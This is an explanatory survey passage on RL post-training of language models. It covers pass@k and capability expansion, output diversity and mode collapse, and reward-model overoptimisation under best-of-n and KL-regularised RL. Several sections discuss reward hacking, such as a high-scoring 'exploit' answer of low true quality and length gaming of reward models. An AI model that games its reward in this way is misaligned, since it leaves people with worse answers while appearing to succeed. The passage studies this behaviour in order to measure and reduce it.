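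When correct answers are too rare, training that rewards only fully correct answers can't get started. It needs partial credit, or easier problems that use the same steps. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* uses partial credit to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that render as pictures. The reward measures how well each picture matches its caption. Two imperfect pictures usually get different scores, so the model can learn from a group of pictures even when none of them is good.

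RL raised the model's score from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100 on a separate test of whether drawings had the requested colours, positions and numbers of objects. The trained model wrote longer programs and built objects from more parts. For example, it drew a motorcycle with four parts early in training and with eight by step 900. The model still used the same few basic shapes, so the improvement seems to come from combining familiar elements better.

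This study estimated that the crossing lies between a million and a hundred million samples, compared with the hundreds or so that Yue and colleagues needed in mathematics. The estimate is a long extrapolation, and it measures quality with the training reward itself, so some of the trained model's lead could come from learning to score well on that reward without giving better answers.

### Agents that search

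When an agent uses tools, one step can depend on what an earlier tool call returned. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who the director is before it can search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it makes. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure success with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use.

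One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. A second copy learned by imitating expert solutions to the same questions. The test had 100 problems in each of three categories, and each model made 64 attempts per problem. The table shows how many problems the reference and RL-trained models solved at least once, with up to five rounds for the search questions.

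| Type of problem | Reference model | RL-trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model's lead grew with k, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. But the counts are very small, with five problems gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search gives ten gains and two losses, which would occur about 4% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which RL training did not cover, there were three gains and three losses. Also, 64 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the reference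 model may have been able to solve some of the five gained problems.

The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. The imitation-trained model solved only 73 of the dependent-search problems. RL solved nine that imitation missed, and imitation solved one that RL missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, in which RL made the agent favour the strategies it already had that more often led to a correct answer. The gain did not come from longer searches, since both the reference model and the RL-trained model stopped improving after about two rounds. On these problems, the training had no benefit for a team that needs one answer per question, as a single attempt succeeded 36.3% of the time before RL and 33.5% after it.

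### Adding solutions the model could not find

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the problems plain RL cannot learn from. The method repeats a cycle three times. Each cycle first samples 256 answers per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model learns to imitate the solutions. The model then trains with GRPO on problems chosen so that enough of them produce some successes.

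Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The reference models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The new models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that their reference models had solved.

These gains come from RL and teaching together. The comparison includes no model that received only the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell from it how much RL contributed. The effect of plain RL also varied widely around the average. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

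Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, yet here, before training, it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. A length limit or a required answer format may have lowered its score, in which case part of its improvement could come from learning to meet those requirements.

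### Sharpening or learning from the reward

According to the sharpening hypothesis, RL mainly makes a model's already likely answers more likely. In its simplest form, sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one, without using any information about which answers are correct.

Sharpening helps only when the model's most likely answers are also good. In the four-answer example, the reference probabilities were 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Sharpening with α = 2 changes them to 0.786, 0.196, 0.018 and 0.0002. The exploit almost disappears, but so does the best answer, and the mean true quality falls from 0.47 to 0.23.

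*Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, from April 2026, tests the hypothesis by training models with the same RL procedure and two different rewards. One reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The other, the likelihood reward, is the log-probability that the untrained model gives to the whole answer, so maximising it is an extreme form of sharpening. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer in percent. The likelihood reward has two columns because performance with it rose early in training and then collapsed.

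| Model and test | Untrained | Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | Likelihood reward, end of training | Correctness reward, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

The collapse occurs because the likelihood reward isn't averaged over tokens, so it favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. When the researchers fixed the response length during training, the Qwen 3B model finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%, still below the 65.8% it reached with the correctness reward under the same restriction.

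Sharpening without training helped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones, raised the untrained Qwen 3B model to 69.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the RL-trained model's single answers. On AIME 2024, it barely improved the 4B model, which reached 30.0%. The most likely answer is often correct on easy problems but much less often on hard ones, where information about correctness is more useful.

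These results count against the idea that confidence alone explains RL's gains, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that RL shifts probability towards correct answers the model could already produce. Training the Qwen 3B model with the correctness reward barely changed its pass@16 on MATH-500, from 87.5% to 87.9%. The 4B model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 45.6% to 66.7%, but in many of the cases where Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one, it did so at much larger k.

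### Measuring the gap on a real task

pass@k assumes a picker that always finds a correct answer when there is one. A team that has no such picker can't use everything the model is able to produce. The same experiments show how much this matters, because they also report majority voting, which returns the final answer that appears most often among the samples.

| Model and test | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, majority of 16 | Untrained, pass@16 | RL-trained, one answer |
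|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 87.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 27.2 | 47.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 45.6 | 40.9 |

On MATH-500, using a perfect verifier to choose among 16 answers from the untrained model would beat a single answer from the trained model by more than 20 points. Choosing by majority vote instead is only about as accurate as the trained model's single answer. A pass@k curve alone would therefore greatly overstate how well selection works in practice, because it assumes a perfect verifier.

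A team can make the same comparison on its own task by estimating pass@n and the accuracy of its scorer's selections from the same batches of answers. The difference at each n is the share of questions on which the scorer selected a wrong answer from a batch that contained a correct one. For the Qwen 3B model on MATH-500, majority voting falls 33.7 points short of a perfect score at n = 16. Voting chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available on 21.2 points' worth of questions, and the other 12.5 points are questions with no correct answer in the batch.

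If the picker causes most of the shortfall, a better scorer is likely to help more than a larger n. When most of it comes from missing answers, the team needs a different generator. RL training can produce one, as it did for image prompts that specified a position, but plain RL will learn little from the unsolved questions. Partial credit, easier related problems or a few solutions from a stronger model can give training more to learn from.

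The team should read some of the rare correct answers before relying on either figure. If a question has only a few possible answers, many of the correct ones may be guesses, which would make the measured pass@n too high.

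## What happens to the diversity of answers

When a reference model overtakes its RL-trained version at large k, it is partly because training made the samples more alike. Best-of-n leaves the samples as varied as before, but users may still see less variety because they see only the top-scoring sample.

Claims about lost diversity can therefore refer to different things. Suppose a writing service invents a main character for each story a user requests. The candidate pool is varied if sixteen samples for one request contain many different characters. The delivered answers are varied if a hundred users who send the same request get different characters. Variety across prompts is low if a sea story and a hospital drama have the same heroine. When an RL-trained model writes one answer per query, its pool and its delivered answers have the same distribution, but with best-of-n the two distributions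 can differ greatly.

### Measuring variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define per-prompt and across-prompt diversity. With K answers to each of N prompts, and a score D for how varied a set of answers is, these are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\})$$

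The study used 500 prompts with 16 answers each. The per-prompt formula works for either a candidate pool or delivered answers, but measuring delivered answers takes many more samples. With best-of-16, each delivered answer is selected from 16 samples, so 16 delivered answers require 256 samples per prompt.

They tried three versions of the diversity measure D. The first scores wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five words and correcting for length. The second scores meaning. It uses a small language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a vector, then subtracts the average cosine similarity between the vectors from one, so the score is low when the answers mean similar things. The third checks whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other. The wording and meaning scores can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse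 in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a model whose stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the wording score after post-training but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on the meaning score.

For short answers, counting exact repeats is enough to measure diversity. Two independent draws match with probability Σp(y)², and the inverse of this sum is the effective number of answers. An even split between two answers gives 2, and a 90:10 split gives 1.22. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide a model's repeat probability by that of a human population. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than people's.

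Training logs usually track entropy per token, which is a poor measure of how varied the answers are. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that variety in meaning rises almost three times as steeply with token entropy in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same entropy can therefore correspond to different amounts of variety before and after training.

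### The same score gap under selection and training

Suppose a model gives each of two good answers half the time, and the scorer rates one 0.001 points higher than the other. Best-of-16 returns the lower-scoring answer only if all sixteen samples are that answer, which happens once in 65,536 batches. Almost every user gets the same answer, even though a batch contains an average of eight copies of each. With n = 2, users get the lower-scoring answer a quarter of the time. Setting n = 1 restores the even split from the next query.

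The optimum of KL-regularised RL depends on the size of the gap. Dividing the tilted distribution's probabilities for two answers gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

so a gap of d multiplies the odds by e^(d/β). At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148, which turns an even split into 99.3% against 0.7%. A gap of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.01. The gap would have to reach 1.1 points before the RL optimum was as lopsided as best-of-16. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

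Optimisation can also increase variety before reducing it. In the four-answer example, the reference model gives 60% of its probability to answer A, which has the lowest score, and the effective number of answers is 2.2. Tilting at β = 1 moves probability from A to the others and raises the effective number to 3.5. At β = 0.1 it falls to 1.0, and the one remaining answer is the exploit. With best-of-16, it is 2.0.

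### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of many good answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone inevitably causes it. The KL penalty should prevent it, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce.

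An answer's probability can be nonzero but still negligible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that start out equally likely, with β set to 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They argue that common settings define a target distribution with a single peak, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would end up with a single peak.

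Most verifiers give all correct answers the same reward, but this doesn't even out how often the model uses each correct method. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

Researchers had often blamed the loss of diversity on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖π_ref), is thought to concentrate a model on one peak of the target distribution, while forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, is supposed to make it cover every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this holds when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either penalty, so the number of peaks depends mainly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β. The title of their ICLR 2026 paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*,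 is stronger than the claim in its abstract, where they write that common settings "tend to specify" targets with a single peak.

They also trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the untrained model already preferred. The formula doesn't fully explain this. With equal rewards, the odds of 1 versus 2 should have stayed as they were in the untrained model, so unless that model hardly ever wrote 2, training made the answers less varied than its target distribution.

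Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training and not its end point. The expected reward multiplies each answer's reward by its current probability, so an answer that already appears more often gets a bigger push. If gradient ascent adjusts the raw scores behind the probabilities, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

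$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where a is the advantage. Take two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one with 0.2. The mean reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the log-odds between them grow at 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 even though their rewards are equal.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the drift towards one of them is slower than Sinha and colleagues conclude. They describe collapse as inevitable and exponentially fast, but the advantages of the correct answers shrink towards zero as the wrong answer disappears, which slows the drift. In this example, the equation predicts that the odds between the correct answers will rise from 1.7 to about 3.7 by the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%. Noise from small batches can push the odds further in a real run. A KL penalty pulls them back towards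 those of the reference model, so the account fits best where developers use little or no penalty, as many now do with verifiers.

### Supervised training, best-of-16 and RLHF compared

Kirk and colleagues made an influential early comparison of the two approaches, using LLaMA models with seven billion parameters. For summarisation, they used the same supervised model and reward model to build a best-of-16 system and a policy trained with PPO, an approach usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They then used GPT-4 to compare each system's summaries with human-written ones.

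On Reddit posts, best-of-16 did best, followed by the RL-trained model and then the supervised one. The order was the same on news articles, which training had not covered, and all three declined by a similar amount. The reward model agreed with human preferences 71.6% of the time on news and 75.8% on Reddit, so most of best-of-16's decline probably came from the generator. On general instructions, however, the RL-trained model came first. It also did much better than the others on multi-step instructions unlike those in its training data.

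For a single prompt, the RL-trained model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's in wording and meaning, though not on the contradiction score. Across prompts, the difference was far smaller. Best-of-16 was at least as varied across prompts as the supervised model in wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the RL-trained model's loss of variety. However, the single-prompt comparison didn't include best-of-16, and selection should reduce variety most among the answers it returns for one prompt.

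In the same experiments, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. They also tried a larger KL penalty, which in theory keeps the policy close to the more varied supervised model. It reduced quality and lowered per-prompt variety further, so training evidently did not converge to the tilted distribution.

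### Variety lost before RL begins

In more recent measurements, much of the loss occurs in other stages of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across the training stages of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers release the data and the intermediate checkpoints. One of the stages is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how the meaning score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

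| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning examples from two teacher models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (examples from a wider range of sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (RL applied directly to the base model) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

RL on its own removed little diversity, even without a KL penalty, which suggests that collapse is avoidable in a normal training run. But the RL-Zero models also learned less, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. There were also exceptions to the averages, such as the RL stage of the Instruct model, which removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Making the Think models answer without written reasoning lowered their accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no diversity, so users can't undo the loss by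 changing the answer format.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) repeats Kirk and colleagues' shift from Reddit to news with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. When trained only on Reddit, the supervised model had a meaning score of 0.46 on news, compared with 0.35 for GRPO and 0.21 for PPO. After supervised fine-tuning on news articles alone, all six methods scored 0.30 or 0.31. When the fine-tuning data mixed Reddit posts and news, PPO scored 0.25 and DPO 0.21, while the other four stayed at 0.30 or 0.31. When the extra data were machine-written summaries, the supervised model scored 0.07, below PPO at 0.22 and GRPO at 0.25.

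Some models' answers are at least as varied as people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human survey answers and human solutions to programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, raising those below it and lowering those above it.

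### When fewer different answers are better

Some of the diversity in a weak model's answers comes from the many ways it can be wrong. To exclude this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, 83% remained.

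*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only distinct outputs that meet a quality standard. Models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors, and two programs were the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. If a base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and a tuned model writes 24 with 12 different behaviours, the tuned model scores higher despite its duplicates. The results roughly followed this pattern. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than supervised ones, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they produced more distinct ones overall. Running without errors is a low standard, though, and a stricter test could change the result.

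Mathematics may need even less variety. On a small Qwen model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better results with reverse KL than with forward KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Lambert argues that RL can move probability towards a new task while leaving the model's earlier knowledge intact, so a model that gives less varied answers to one prompt hasn't necessarily forgotten other things.

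Losing diversity does more harm when a system relies on several independent attempts. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from a majority vote over 16 samples, and the other gained 7.

Losing diversity also does harm when people reasonably disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, one of which 80% of people prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns this preference into a reward gap of ln 4, so at β = 0.1 the RL optimum favours the majority's answer by 4¹⁰ to 1 and gives it 99.9999% of the time. With a 51:49 split, it gives the majority's answer only 60% of the time. Best-of-16 with the same reward model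 gives that answer 99.998% of the time in both cases. But if people disagree because of careless labelling, favouring the majority removes noise, much as a vote would.

A strong default is less of a problem if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to take the other side. As training went on, the models followed this instruction less often, whether trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. They failed mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side and left the default mostly in place. The training data was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training may do less damage.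 Selection does not affect the generator's ability to take either side, but a scorer with the same bias can still filter out the side that the user asked for.

### Training that keeps several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum has several peaks. Within each batch, their method, called MARA, takes the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

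$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Putting this into the tilted distribution cancels the reference probability of y, so all good answers become equally likely. At β = 0.1, a correct answer fifteen times rarer than z gets a bonus of 0.27. In many runs of the task of writing 1 or 2, the model then learned to give both answers about equally often. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a creative chat task.

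| Training | Reward from a separate reward model | Meaning score | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Quality rose, but the evidence that variety increased is weaker. The meaning score didn't recover, and the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so even the largest gain over GRPO could be due to chance.

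Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the fraction of the group that has the same outcome. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. In theory, training then converges to a distribution where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability out. The rescaled version covered all four and cut the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was only about 29%. The method is best suited to rewards of 0 or 1. With graded rewards, a hundred poor answers worth 0.1 each would together get ten times the probability of one excellent answer worth 1. The method also requires a way to tell whether two samples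 have the same outcome, which is easy for a number but hard for an essay.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights, so that α rewards entropy and β penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

With α = β, this is the ordinary tilted distribution. With α = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, an 80:20 preference produces an 80:20 split of answers. Values of α between these two settings worked best on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They balanced quality and variety better than raising the temperature, which soon produced strings that weren't words, and they improved best-of-n accuracy on hard mathematics problems. The entropy bonuses common in RL are orders of magnitude smaller than the ones Slocum and colleagues used, which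 may be why they often fail to prevent collapse.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the objective but change the training pairs. They sample a pool of answers and train the model to prefer the most unusual of the good ones over the most typical of the bad ones. Before this training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model asked to invent a random person chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and occupations than ordinary DPO on fresh samples, and 74.6% more variety in a story task, with similar win rates. Ordinary DPO lost more variety when it trained on fresh samples than on a fixed set, because each round's repetitive answers became the next round's training data.

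A team using selection can get a similar effect by choosing at random among the candidates that score within a small margin of the top score. If two equally likely answers score 0.001 points apart, any margin above 0.001 restores the even split between them.

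## How true quality falls when the score is pushed too far

In the four-answer example, where the rare exploit D has the highest score and the lowest quality, stronger optimisation first improves the answers and then makes them worse. We can see how far quality falls under each method by using larger values of n and smaller values of β than in the earlier tables.

| Method | Probability of the exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
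|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.15 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.47 | 2.47 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-256 | 0.92 | 2.92 | −0.77 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.34 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.84 | −0.56 |

For best-of-n, the mean true quality is

$$Q(n) = 3\,(0.99)^n - (0.9)^n - (0.6)^n - 1$$

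Here 0.6ⁿ is the chance that every draw is A, and 0.9ⁿ is the chance that no draw beats B. Both soon become tiny, leaving almost no weak answers for extra draws to replace. The chance that a batch contains no exploit, 0.99ⁿ, shrinks much more slowly. This term is multiplied by 3 because the exploit replaces answer C, lowering quality from 2 to −1. Quality peaks at 1.38 with 13 draws. From 71 draws on, the selected answers are worse on average than a single unselected draw, although their mean proxy score is about 2.5.

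Tilting goes through the same two stages. Lowering β first moves probability from A to B and C. But tilting also multiplies D's probability relative to C's by e^(1/β), which grows as β falls. D starts out one-ninth as likely as C and overtakes it once β falls below 0.46. True quality peaks at about 0.89, near β = 0.77.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised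 a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

They found that the gold reward follows a simple curve if it is plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial policy's reward set to zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

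The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means the gain fades sooner. The RL formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried either fitted the data less well or extrapolated worse.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gold reward of a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats and corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The reward returns to its starting level at four times that divergence. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, so its decline is more gradual.

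Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold reward well in an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This advance prediction is the best evidence for the law, because a curve with two free constants can fit many sets of points after the fact. For RL, they checked only that a fit to the early part of the runs extrapolated to the later part. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method.

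The constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For RL, the same value of a worked for every size, and only b changed, falling as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the results substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect.

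Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Noise and extrapolation

Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to different kinds of error in the proxy, which they discuss as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent random noise. High-scoring answers then tend to be good and lucky at once. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an answer rises by

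$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each extra point of proxy score. When the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real. The gold reward falls short of the proxy's promise, but it never turns down. This kind of error lowers a.

True quality can turn downward only if its relation to the score changes as optimisation goes on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The model may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation will eventually produce answers that are longer than any in that data and no better for the extra length. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of b, and that larger reward models have a smaller b because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

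The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can behave very differently. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters. At n = 10, selection returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it returned a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would judge the sponge the better answer. The gold model stands in for human judgement and has errors of its own, which the experiment can't measure.

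### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

RL reaches a given gold reward at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, and its gold reward also starts to fall at a much higher divergence. The two methods increase divergence in different ways, so these differences don't show that best-of-n is the better optimiser or that RL is the safer one.

The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In RL without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Some of this divergence is unrelated to the reward. If training makes a model begin every answer with a phrase that the reference model uses once in 150 answers, and changes nothing else, the divergence rises by ln 150, or about 5 nats, while answer quality may stay the same. A small, targeted change can also alter a model's behaviour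 substantially with little divergence.

The tilted distribution, which is the optimum of KL-regularised RL, achieves its expected score with the least possible KL divergence from the starting model, so PPO's extra divergence comes from the path it takes during training. In experiments described below, PPO runs reached a divergence of around 150 nats, while best-of-12,500 reached 8.4.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how hard a method has optimised. The gold-reward curves for RL and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy score. RL at first has a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n, but it peaks at a higher gold reward. Human judges also preferred PPO in *AlpacaFarm*, though they preferred selection in WebGPT. In the four-answer example, selection has the higher peak, at 1.38 against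 0.89 for tilting, because the exploit has the top score. Which method reaches the higher peak therefore depends partly on where the scorer's errors are.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that RL reached at a given divergence, but not the gold reward. It made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's drift even without a penalty.

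Their law also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels would help. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stretches and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If a and b stay constant and the distances d add up, the final gold reward rises by b·d·ln k. Four stretches would more than double the gain at the point where a single run would peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stretches become very short.

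### How the best n grows with the training data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

The data and the divergence each limit the gain, and the lower limit applies. The theoretical model treats the answers' gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up.

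The argument for the divergence limit starts from a standard inequality. For any function f of the answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Take f to be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t is any positive number. The reference model chooses without regard to reward, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Writing Δ for the average gain over the reference model and dividing by t gives

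$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

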